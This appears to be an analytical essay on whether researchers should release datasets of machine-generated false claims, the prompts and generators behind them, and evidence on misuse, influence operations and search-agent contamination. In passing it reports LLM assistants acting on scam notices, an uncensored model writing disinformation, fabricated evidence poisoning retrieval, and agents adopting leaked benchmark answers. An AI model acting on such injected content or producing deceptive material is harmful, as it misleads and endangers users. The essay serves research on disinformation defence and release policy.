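*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared many kinds of detector using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models trained on samples of human and machine text scored at least 0.994 on more text of the same kind, but no detector remained reliable when both the LLM and the subject matter changed. The LLM Mistral-7B scored between 0.36 and 0.54 when asked to pick out its own answers, which is no better than guessing. Unlike Zellers and colleagues, who had trained Grover to detect generated text, Baidya and colleagues only prompted Mistral.

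The more modest claim that detectors need samples of the text they will face has held up. The Grover experiments had already suggested this. A detector with only 16 to 256 suitable samples did no better than chance, but adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. This supports publishing generated text more than it supports publishing the generator. The samples go out of date, though, as new LLMs replace the ones that wrote them. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) describes defences as struggling to keep pace, and reports that experts prefer provenance standards, which record where content came from, to purely technical detection tools.

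None of this would help much with a claim like the one about Budapest's rank. A reader who knows that a machine wrote a sentence still doesn't know whether it is false. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on statistical patterns instead of evidence, and they suggested FEVER-style claim verification as a next step. In his essay, Zellers also noted that detectors performed poorly on passages of up to two sentences, and a generated claim is usually one sentence. The defensive case for releasing such claims therefore depends on their value for training and testing fact-checkers.

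### Where the arguments for publication are strong

Generated claims are valuable when human-labelled examples are scarce, as QACG's results showed. Only groups with the necessary hardware and patience can run the code to produce their own. A fact-checking organisation may have neither, and with a ready-made file it wouldn't need to run the code.

The argument that publishing the claims lets others find errors is harder to answer. Outsiders could discover the giveaway wording in FEVER only because its claims were public. Wadden and colleagues found a similar problem in COVIDFact, another group's dataset, in which software had negated claims about Covid-19 by replacing important words. They reported that this made the labels "somewhat noisy", and suspected that the noise was why models' scores varied so much more on COVIDFact than on two comparable datasets. Both findings concern claims that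 other people were using to train and test models. Researchers could learn what kinds of mistakes a generator makes by running its code again, but not which mistakes were in the data behind a published result.

Publishers can also point to precedent. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, names two popular early datasets, FEVER, which has hand-written claims, and LIAR, which has real claims checked by PolitiFact. Both made false statements available in bulk, so it seems odd to treat a new dataset as dangerous merely because software generated its claims.

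Earlier datasets of false claims, such as LIAR and FEVER, give only limited support for publishing generated ones, because researchers' long tolerance of a practice doesn't show that it is harmless. LIAR's false claims were also in circulation before the dataset existed, and each had a published fact-check, which newly generated falsehoods lack. FEVER is a closer comparison because its annotators made up new false claims too, and it shows that withholding claims needs a better reason than their being false.

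### "An LLM could write this anyway"

The MINT team's third reason is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. It is a good argument against concerns about deliberate misuse, because someone who can get false passages from an LLM in a few seconds gains little from a file of old ones, especially if the file is about trivia.

The ease of generating such passages with an LLM doesn't reduce the risk of unintended uptake. A deliberate deceiver without the file could ask an LLM for similar passages, but a crawler collects only text that is already on the web. Publishing the file adds 10,278 passages that a crawler could collect.

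The link to benchmark questions does not help here either. Each passage supports a wrong answer to a question people use to test AI systems. This makes the passages poor propaganda, but an LLM that learned from them could do worse on those questions for reasons unrelated to its ability. Becker and colleagues describe the passages as "written to mislead an LLM", so an AI system that picks up the file by accident is close to the kind of reader they were meant for. Their experiments also show that relevant false passages do mislead an LLM when it reads them alongside a question.

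The choice of topics offers some protection against both dangers, because an AI system that repeats a wrong answer to a trivia question will seldom hurt anyone. That protection doesn't extend to ContextConflict's false biomedical evidence. Publishers could also argue that the web already contains so much false text that one more dataset makes no practical difference. That may be right, but it depends on how AI systems respond to small amounts of false text, and neither Becker and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues make this argument in defending their releases.

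## The case for restricting the generator as well

QACG, MPCG and MINT differ in their decisions about publishing false text, but all three publicly explain how to generate more. Some researchers now restrict the method too, and a few treat it as more dangerous than the text. A generator, unlike a fixed list of claims, can produce new ones about current events.

### Publishing claims and withholding prompts

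Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) came close to reversing the 2021 policy in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They studied whether people and LLMs judge unfamiliar claims better after learning the persuasive tricks that misinformation relies on. To identify these tricks, they had an LLM note the tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages. Two researchers then reduced about 28,000 descriptions of tactics to 48 strategies, such as appeals to fear and false attribution. The team measured how common the strategies were and which kinds often appeared together, and turned the results into a briefing for readers.

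The same patterns can also help people write false claims, so Guo and colleagues tested this. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 news events, using five sets of instructions. One set gave only a short description of the event, and the other four added different amounts of information about the strategies. LLM-simulated readers found the claims written with that information slightly more believable, and the researchers cite this as their reason for restricting some of the material.

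Their policy differs from code-only release on almost every item.

| Material | Code-only release (QACG's promise, MPCG) | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that generate the claims | Public | On request |
| Prompts, if the generator uses them | Public | On request |
| Claims used in the experiments | Withheld, apart from examples in the paper | 280 claims (240 false, 40 true), public once the paper is accepted |
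| Larger set of generated claims | Withheld | 2,000 claims, on request |
| Source material | Already public (Wikipedia, PolitiFact) | Fact-checked claims already public, strategy labels on request |

They will judge each request individually, considering the applicant's credentials, purpose and commitment to reducing the risk of misuse.

A fixed list, such as the 240 false claims, might be safer to release than a generator. The claims concern eight events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a Baltimore bridge in March 2024, so they would be useless to someone who wanted to mislead voters next month. With the prompts, that person could replace the short description of the event with one of the election and generate new false claims. The study used each request to GPT-4o to generate ten claims.

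Guo and colleagues don't make this argument about age. They say they worry that people could use the restricted material to build or fine-tune models for deceptive persuasion, which explains why they also withhold 2,000 claims that are just as dated. GPT-4o listed the strategies it used in each claim, so someone could use the set to train another model to write the same way.

A training set for this purpose might not need to be large. *Beyond Belief* trained a small LLM on 498 examples to refuse false instructions, and in one test the share of real-world attacks it acted on fell from 78% to 27%. This training taught the model caution, but teaching one to deceive could take similarly few examples. In that case, even the 240 public claims might have some value as training data, since 192 of them came from instructions that included the strategies.

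### How much the restriction protects

An outsider could rebuild much of what Guo and colleagues restrict. Their supplement defines all 48 strategies, gives the frequency of each and outlines the five sets of instructions. A chart in the paper shows how often the broader groups of strategies appear together. The researchers also plan to publish the prompts they used to label the fact-checked claims, so anyone who can pay for the LLM calls could label the public claims again. The main part that stays private is the set of topic-specific strategy combinations, and adding these to the general combinations did not make the generated claims more believable.

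The briefing has also already reached a fairly wide audience. Of the 749 US adults in the analysis of the human experiment, 285 had read it. The researchers excluded three responses that came through a leaked survey link.

A rebuilt version would be imperfect, but a propagandist only needs instructions that work about as well. The imperfection is a bigger problem for scientists who want to repeat the study. The supplement gives the exact wording of the simpler messages that some participants read, such as a reminder to consider whether each claim is accurate, but omits the text of the strategy briefing. Other researchers can therefore repeat the comparison conditions from the paper alone, but they must apply for the briefing to repeat the main condition exactly.

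The restriction also withholds the briefing, a possible defence meant to help readers. The benefit may be small, because the briefing didn't significantly improve people's average ability to tell true claims from false ones, although it did appear to help with claims on unfamiliar topics.

### Other ways to divide the material

The *Beyond Belief* team will share 196 false notices only on request. The notices contain requests to hand over login details, make payments or change arrangements such as schedules and locations.

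These notices are an exception to the idea that finished text is safer than a method. The organisations in them are fictional, but a scammer could put in a real name and reuse the notice for years. The notices also work on AI assistants. Even after rating a notice untrustworthy, the five LLMs in the study carried out the harmful action between 27% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. However, the study found no significant difference in success between its notices and real scam text messages. A scammer who already has messages that work would gain little from the file, so releasing it may add little risk.

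Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, made nearly the opposite choice from Guo and colleagues. They printed their propaganda prompts in an appendix "for transparency and reproducibility" but chose to share their fine-tuning data only on request. That data, intended for training an LLM to write less propaganda, pairs propagandistic articles with neutral ones on the same point and marks the neutral ones as preferred. After the most effective kind of training, a detector classified 10% of the model's articles as propaganda, down from 77%.

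Restricting this data makes sense because someone could swap the preferred and rejected articles and train a model to write like the rejected ones. The prompts reveal much less, since they essentially ask for a persuasive article in the style of propaganda. When GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 were given these prompts, the detector classified their articles as propaganda 99% of the time. Some other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the same request. Jose and colleagues call the experiment's challenges trivial and think it would help malicious actors only marginally.

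*Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that generates disinformation in order to find more of it. A fact-checker enters a theme, such as the idea that carbon dioxide is merely plant food. An LLM writes ten texts promoting it, and the system looks for real texts that resemble them. The researchers published their code and used only LLMs that were already public. One was a version of Google's Gemma with its safety training removed, which they included in case the standard version refused.

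Upravitelev and colleagues leave to future work whether researchers should publish models they have fine-tuned to write disinformation and, if so, how they could control the release. Their results suggest that such a model would have added little to their search tool, because the standard Gemma didn't refuse to write any of the 170 texts they requested. But the version without safety training gave somewhat better search results, which they tentatively attribute to its shorter and more direct writing.

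*Persona Generators* (2026), a paper about software that invents varied fictional people, describes releasing only the generator code as a safeguard, because the code calls existing LLMs that "retain their own safety policies". None of these projects uses that rationale for publishing code. The safeguard can work when the code depends on a company's hosted LLM, which the company can monitor and update. It fails if users can switch to an LLM that doesn't refuse, as MPCG's creators did.

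### GPT-2, the precedent from 2019

The best-known decision to hold back a text generator was OpenAI's, in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use such systems to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI released a technical paper, the code for producing text, and a smaller model with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code, and the training data.

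OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, one with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

In May, OpenAI also published text samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings, to help researchers study detection and bias. For the next six months, anyone could read text from the full model, but OpenAI gave the model itself only to selected partners. Guo and colleagues chose the same division.

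*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. The researchers found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. Those people seemed to know little about the technology, and their interest had declined by mid-May. The researchers believed that media coverage of the original announcement had prompted the discussion. They acknowledged that they could easily have missed state-backed groups.

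Research by OpenAI's outside partners provided arguments both for and against restricting GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which supports the view that a generator is risky because people can repurpose it. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the model with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full version.

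By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weak evidence that delaying GPT-2's release worked. The delay may have prevented misuse, or few people may have wanted to misuse the model anyway, and OpenAI would have seen little misuse in either case.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Two people linked to Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that doing so was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions that motivated people could build on.

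OpenAI still regarded the experiment as worthwhile. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, head of the institute that had helped develop Grover and release it in stages, approved of the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Opinion had been divided from the start. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the decision because fake media had never been so easy to make, while another essay in the magazine asked OpenAI to open-source the model.

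Some later attempts at staged release have not lasted as long. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Authors as gatekeepers

When a generator is restricted, the people who made it usually decide who gets it. They may have good reasons to be careful, but they also have an interest in how others judge their work. A researcher who suspects a mistake in a published result may have to ask the people who produced it for the material needed to prove the mistake.

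OpenAI had practical difficulties sharing GPT-2 privately with researchers. It gave four research institutions access to the larger models after what Solaiman and colleagues call extensive negotiation. They found that no standard agreement suited every partner, that each additional partner increased the risk of a leak, and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers who couldn't afford to train their own models. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics projects do with data.

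*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* addresses the conflict of interest more directly. The 2021 report proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors needn't fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. The proposal concerns large models from well-resourced developers, and a board may be excessive for a university group with a set of prompts. In the Guo study, the authors themselves decide who gets access, set no deadline for a reply, and name no outside body to which an applicant could appeal.

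They do reduce the problem by planning to publish the 280 claims, the ratings and the analysis code. Anyone can then recalculate the main results and look for faulty claims in the experiment, which is more than MPCG's policy allows. But outsiders will have to request the prompts and the 2,000 claims for the test of whether the strategies make false claims more believable.

### When capable generators are already public

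Secrecy was more useful in 2019 than it is now. GPT-2 was unusual when OpenAI announced it, and reproducing it took skill and money. Propagandists can now download an LLM that writes far better. The prompts that Guo and colleagues withhold would only adjust the output of GPT-4o, a model they didn't build and don't control.

Guo and colleagues partly accept this objection. They say that the tactics in their playbook are already widespread, but that collecting and organising them may make them easier to use. This is plausible for people who know little about persuasion, but less so for an experienced propagandist, who probably knows that fear and false authority work.

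In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its model even though others could reproduce it. It expected the delay to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. The delay did give OpenAI's partners and others time to study misuse and detection. A restriction with no end date provides no such period of preparation, so it must be justified by the misuse it prevents for as long as it lasts.

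The case for restriction is therefore stronger for some parts of a generator than for others. A short prompt that asks a public LLM for propaganda is hardly worth withholding. Weights trained specifically to deceive save a misuser the work of collecting data and training a model, and a large labelled dataset that could produce such weights saves the work of collecting data. Restricting either can still slow down people who lack the skill or money to make their own, even when ordinary LLMs are available to everyone.

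## Does a published set help people who want to deceive?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for estimating the marginal risk of large general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is the harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. The same idea is behind the MINT team's argument that an LLM could write its passages anyway. With little change, the method also applies to a file of claims.

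### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues based their steps on threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. For generated claims, an analyst would:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the claims, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of that harm already happens without the file.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as moderation on social media.
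4. Look for evidence that the file adds something to the existing harm, or gets past the existing defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against whatever it adds.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six, and four had no real evidence on the fourth step. One of those four, Musser's 2023 study of disinformation, showed that LLMs make propaganda cheaper to write, but not whether anyone wants more of it or whether it works. It also left out the cost of distributing propaganda, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger than the cost of writing it.

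The method can also show that a release increases harm. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had considerably increased the harm from fake sexual images, because people with little skill could use them to depict a specific person.

Marginal risk has limits as a guide to release, however. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and their definition excludes unintended harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, since people can modify a model afterwards. It also reports that most evaluations of open models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools. The same is true of generated claims. Hardly any of the release decisions described so far rest on a measurement of marginal risk, and most rest on a judgement about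 it.

### A file of swapped facts

QACG's file is the easier case, since it offers little help to someone who wants false claims on a chosen subject. It holds only about 19 refuted claims per Wikipedia article, and anyone can make another in a few seconds by changing a name or number in a Wikipedia sentence. Existing defences also work fairly well against this sort of error, because a reader who doubts a claim about Budapest's rank can look it up.

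The file would be more useful to someone who wanted many false claims on any subject, such as a vandal trying to fill a reference site with small, plausible mistakes. It would save them the trouble of running a generator. But the site's editors could download the same file and search the site for its sentences, which they couldn't do with errors the vandal had generated in private.

The risk of releasing false biomedical claims is harder to judge, because few readers can check them and the harm could be serious. But an LLM generated Med-V1's claims, and a deceiver could use one to generate more. The dangerous subject therefore does little to raise the estimate of how much publishing the claims helps deceivers, though it makes a wrong estimate more harmful.

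### Claims written to persuade

How much a set like MPCG's helps people who want to deceive depends on which LLM they could use instead. The standard version of the LLM often refused to write partisan rewrites, so the claims would offer something new to a person with access only to an LLM like that. Anyone who can download the uncensored version gains much less. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, but warn against assuming that the safeguards on closed models work. The uncensored LLM is already public, so it seems the more realistic baseline for anyone organised enough to run a campaign.

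A persuasive set could still help deceivers if its claims were better than any they would otherwise have. Guo and colleagues came closest to testing this, using their 2,000 false claims, 400 for each of the five sets of instructions. They had GPT-4o-mini simulate 100 US adults, based on real people's survey answers, and rate how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. For comparison, it also rated claims that had circulated about the same events and that fact-checkers had reviewed.

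| What GPT-4o received, or the source of the claims | Average believability |
|---|---|
| A short description of the event | 2.68 |
| The description and a list of 48 persuasion strategies | 2.79 |
| The description, 13 broader groups of strategies, and how common each group is | 2.87 |
| As above, plus which groups tend to appear together | 2.94 |
| As above, but with the combinations typical of the topic | 2.93 |
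| Matched claims that had circulated | 3.13 |

Knowledge of the strategies raised believability by at most 0.26 points, about 4% of the scale's range. The largest single increase came from the list of 48 strategies, which is public. Even the most believable generated set scored lower than the claims that had circulated. These ratings suggest that a propagandist would find more believable material in a fact-checker's archive than by applying for the 2,000 claims. The comparison slightly favours the archive, though, because some of the matched claims may have been true or partly true. Fact-checkers had rated only 76% of the claims in the full collection false.

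The more serious weakness is that the raters were language models, not people. Guo and colleagues used simulated readers partly because they thought it inappropriate to show participants so much deliberately persuasive falsehood. That is a good reason, but their other experiments show that simulated readers' ratings differ greatly from people's. In those experiments, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims 0.77 points more believable than false ones, while people who saw a sample of the same claims rated the true ones 2.05 points more believable. A briefing on persuasion strategies widened the gap by 1.29 points for the model and by a statistically insignificant 0.23 points for people.

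A gain of 0.26 among simulated readers is therefore weak evidence of the gain among real ones. The gain also varies between models. On average, GPT-4o-mini rated the claims from the three best-informed sets of instructions 0.18 points above the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a quarter of the claims, the difference was 0.08.

### What experiments with people have found

There is better evidence that people believe AI-written falsehoods in general. Guo and colleagues cite two early experiments (Spitale et al., 2023; Goldstein et al., 2024) to support the view that AI-written falsehoods are as persuasive as human-written ones. Spitale's team tested GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so these results may not describe current models.

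If AI text is about as persuasive as human text, generated claims can deceive people, but a propagandist who can already write would only save time by using them.

Later experiments have found LLMs more persuasive than people in some settings. Guo and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that LLM messages shifted people's attitudes on policy, and Salvi and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic personal information about their opponents. A published file of claims can't reproduce GPT-4's advantage in those debates, because its sentences are the same for every reader and can't be adapted to objections.

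*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* bears more directly on fixed text. It reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that used a misleading article written by an AI. The article influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a person or a machine had written it. A warning beforehand about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's content afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the warning and the correction together eliminated it.

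This matters for the fifth step, the ease of defence. A specific correction helps readers, but a notice that a machine wrote the text seems to offer them little protection. Datasets built for fact verification often pair each refuted claim with the evidence that refutes it. This makes a claim taken from the dataset easier to correct, but only if someone recognises where it came from.

The most recent human results are from the trial of 749 US adults that Guo and colleagues ran in July 2026. The 155 participants who received no briefing rated false claims an average of 3.03 out of 7 for believability, and true ones 5.08. Given one true claim and one false claim, they would rate the true one higher about 76% of the time. The false claims came from the set of 240 that the researchers plan to publish, so the ratings are some direct evidence about that set. Its claims aren't very convincing on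 average, though a few may be.

All these experiments measure whether false text deceives readers, but none measures how much a particular file helps a deceiver. A study of that would be uncomfortable to run but not difficult. Researchers could give one group of volunteers the file and an LLM, give another group only the LLM, and see whose claims readers believed more.

### What weaker detectors are worth to an attacker

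Besides persuasive wording, a deceiver might want claims that automatic detectors misjudge. Chong and colleagues report that detectors' scores fell by up to 49.7% on MPCG's claims.

That figure is the relative drop in the best detector's score, from 71.7 to 36.1. The detector was a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, and the scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "true", "half true" and "false". Random guessing would score about 33 if the labels were equally common, so the detector had become nearly useless on these claims. The score for GPT-4o-mini, which was given no examples, fell less, from 68.4 to 41.8.

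Part of the drop probably comes from how the test was set up. To keep the comparison controlled, Chong and colleagues gave the detectors the evidence PolitiFact had used for the original claim, even though a rewrite may assert something this evidence doesn't cover. They also ran 300 generated claims through a tool that estimates whether a claim can be checked. It classed 28 as checkable as they stood and 203 as checkable only with a web search. The researchers took this to mean that important information was often missing.

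The reference labels are also unreliable. Chong and colleagues tested the LLM that had assigned them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a detector. Its best score on the first round of rewrites was only 44.4, measured against labels it had produced under different instructions. If the LLM's judgments are that inconsistent, a detector's low score may partly reflect bad labels.

Even with a real drop of this size, it is hard to tell how much an attacker would benefit. An attacker wants false claims to pass as true, but macro-F1 also falls when a detector labels a true claim false or a half-true claim true. The overall score doesn't show how often the detector labeled false claims as true.

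The detectors' scores fell sharply at the first round of rewriting and then levelled off, and DeBERTa scored slightly higher on the third round than on the first. Chong and colleagues conclude that the detectors are vulnerable to shifts in style but fairly steady after that. The weakness therefore lies in the detectors and doesn't depend on these 10,170 claims. Claims change anyway as people repeat them. Publishing the set would give attackers examples of a problem that already exists and give people who build detectors something to test against. The experiments on reworded claims in *When Claims Evolve* suggest that training on such examples may help mainly with rewording of the same kind.

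Detectors that read a claim's text are also only one defence. Kapoor and colleagues mention moderation based on how accounts behave and how they are connected, which clever wording does not help an operator evade.

### Is text what deceivers lack?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees few of them. A small, active group consumes most of them, seeking them out because of distrust in institutions or strong partisan views. People have limited attention, so most of an extra million false posts would go unread.

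They make a similar argument about quality. Reliable content is so much more common than misinformation that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before AI shifted the balance between them. They also think the main difficulty is reaching people, which better text does little to make easier. If they are right, a published file of false claims gives deceivers more of something they already have in surplus.

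Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concludes that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. Much of their case rests on how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. Spending on the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, yet an analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election choices at zero. They cite another study in which about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite a review covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and tend to be too sceptical of true news.

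The evidence on advertising is strong, but advertising is a different kind of influence from false claims, because voters know it is meant to persuade them. A false claim can also do damage without changing anyone's politics, for example by sending people to the wrong polling station. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that the effects could be larger elsewhere. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* criticises the early alarm for resting on very little evidence, but says researchers are "still working in the dark". So it is somewhat reassuring that no large effect was found in 2024, but less so than if the effect had been measured well.

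One of their assumptions is also out of date. In 2023, they set aside the idea that chatbots might build relationships with people to mislead them, calling it entirely speculative. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had described a scam network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. The case involved fraud rather than political propaganda, but it shows AI helping deceivers reach and hold an audience as well as write. A fixed list of claims would not help them reach or hold an audience.

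### What real campaigns have used

Companies and journalists have described quite a few influence operations that used AI. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helped operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem. Without a credible way to get content in front of people, he said in a report carried by LAist, "you're going to struggle getting it across". Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models* summarises similar findings from OpenAI in February 2026, saying that engagement depended largely on an account's reach and size, not on whether AI had written the posts.

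Operators have responded by borrowing credibility from real news sites, experts and research. In OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025), accounts that were probably Chinese used ChatGPT to write long Spanish articles, which Latin American news sites then published. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for an operation promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it, and much of its research appeared to be copied.

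OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 has the most detailed examples. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research. But the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these falsehoods spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

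The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The comparison is useful because the same people produced both kinds of text with the same tool, but only the articles had editors and established readerships. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern across the campaigns it examined, with stories in established outlets apparently reaching more people than fake accounts did.

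Russian operators ran what NPR said was the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had yet seen. They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The scheme depended on impersonation, so a dataset of false claims would not have made it noticeably easier.

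Supply and distribution are less separate than the 2023 argument suggested. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had done more than save the Iranians time. It gave them English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thinks they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. Better writing can therefore improve distribution by getting an article past an editor. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes another network that asked ChatGPT for code to help run accounts on several platforms, so AI can also do some of the work of distribution.

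OpenAI's evidence is also imperfect. It sees what people do with its own products, and may miss operators who run an open LLM on their own computers. It has a commercial interest in concluding that AI made little difference. Some of its information about the Russian work comes from reports the operators wrote for their superiors, and it found that the operators had sometimes taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. However, OpenAI checked the campaigns' reach itself, and other outlets confirmed parts of the story.

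These operators used AI to write text to order, such as a long article about a current war, a pitch to a particular editor, or a forged document for a local dispute. They can get such text from an LLM on the day they need it, but not from an old file of wrong rankings. Even a file of partisan rewrites would match the subject, language and week only by luck.

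## Do AI systems pick up published false claims and repeat them?

The 2021 warning about crawlers applies even if propagandists have no use for a file of false claims, because the harm it describes doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive. For a claim to cause this harm, a search tool or training crawl must collect it, an AI system must treat it as true even if other text contradicts it, and the system must repeat it to someone who asks about the subject.

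Researchers have studied most of these steps, but mainly with text other than generated claims. Their findings depend largely on whether a system reads the false text while answering a question or learned from it during training.

### Search agents and copied test answers

An agent that searches the web can find a dataset and rely on it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, showed this with three of Perplexity's search agents. The researchers gave them the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test used to compare AI systems, and logged the pages the agents retrieved. Each agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. The share was about 1% for a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for a test of graduate-level science.

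In one log, an agent worked out an answer, compared it with the answer in the copied test, and chose the copied one. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents did better on questions where they had found a copy, by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and 20 for another. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy dropped by about 15%.

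The copied answers were correct, though, and it is reasonable for an agent to trust an answer key over its own wrong calculation. The search was also unusually easy, because the published text matched the question almost word for word. Someone who asks a chatbot about Budapest is unlikely to type a sentence from QACG's file. MINT is more like the datasets in this experiment because it contains benchmark questions. An agent that searched for one of those questions could find a passage meant to mislead it, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

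Han and colleagues also tested agents based on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models, but these agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that several of the search tools couldn't read Hugging Face's dataset previews. If so, a software limitation protected these agents in 2025, and a later version could remove it.

### Ordinary web pages expose more than data files

A year later, in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face. They used six medical benchmarks and worked mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning outsiders can inspect step by step. They sorted what the searches returned into three groups: results that only pointed towards a benchmark, pages that contained the wording of a question but not its answer, and pages that contained both.

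The agent read a page with the answer for 23 of 2,450 questions on MedXpertQA, or about 1%, and for 507 of 2,089 on MedMCQA, or 24%. MedMCQA is an older collection of exam questions, and exam-preparation sites and forums have reposted many of them. In one case that Wang and colleagues traced, the agent found a question's answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its earlier line of reasoning. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

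They also checked Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Gemini's agent had hardly ever fetched a Hugging Face page in the 2025 study, so the format of a page may matter more than whether its contents are public. The two studies used different questions and versions of the agent, so the comparison is only suggestive.

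The main concern with generated claims is therefore that people will repost them on ordinary web pages. Exam questions spread this way because students want to practise on them, but hundreds of thousands of wrong statements about films and rankings have no comparable audience. Political rewrites like MPCG's would find an audience more easily, which is a reason to be glad that Chong and colleagues withheld theirs.

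### What a false passage does to the model that reads it

When a search tool gives an LLM a false passage, the passage does affect the answer. Two early papers, both cited by Becker and colleagues, found this. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), by Du, Bosselut and Manning, found that adding fabricated evidence to the material that fact-verification systems consult could sharply reduce their accuracy. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) found that misinformation written by LLMs could make question-answering systems give worse answers. Liangming Pan and Wenhu Chen, who worked on the 2023 paper, had also worked on QACG, so they were studying part of the danger they had warned about in 2021.

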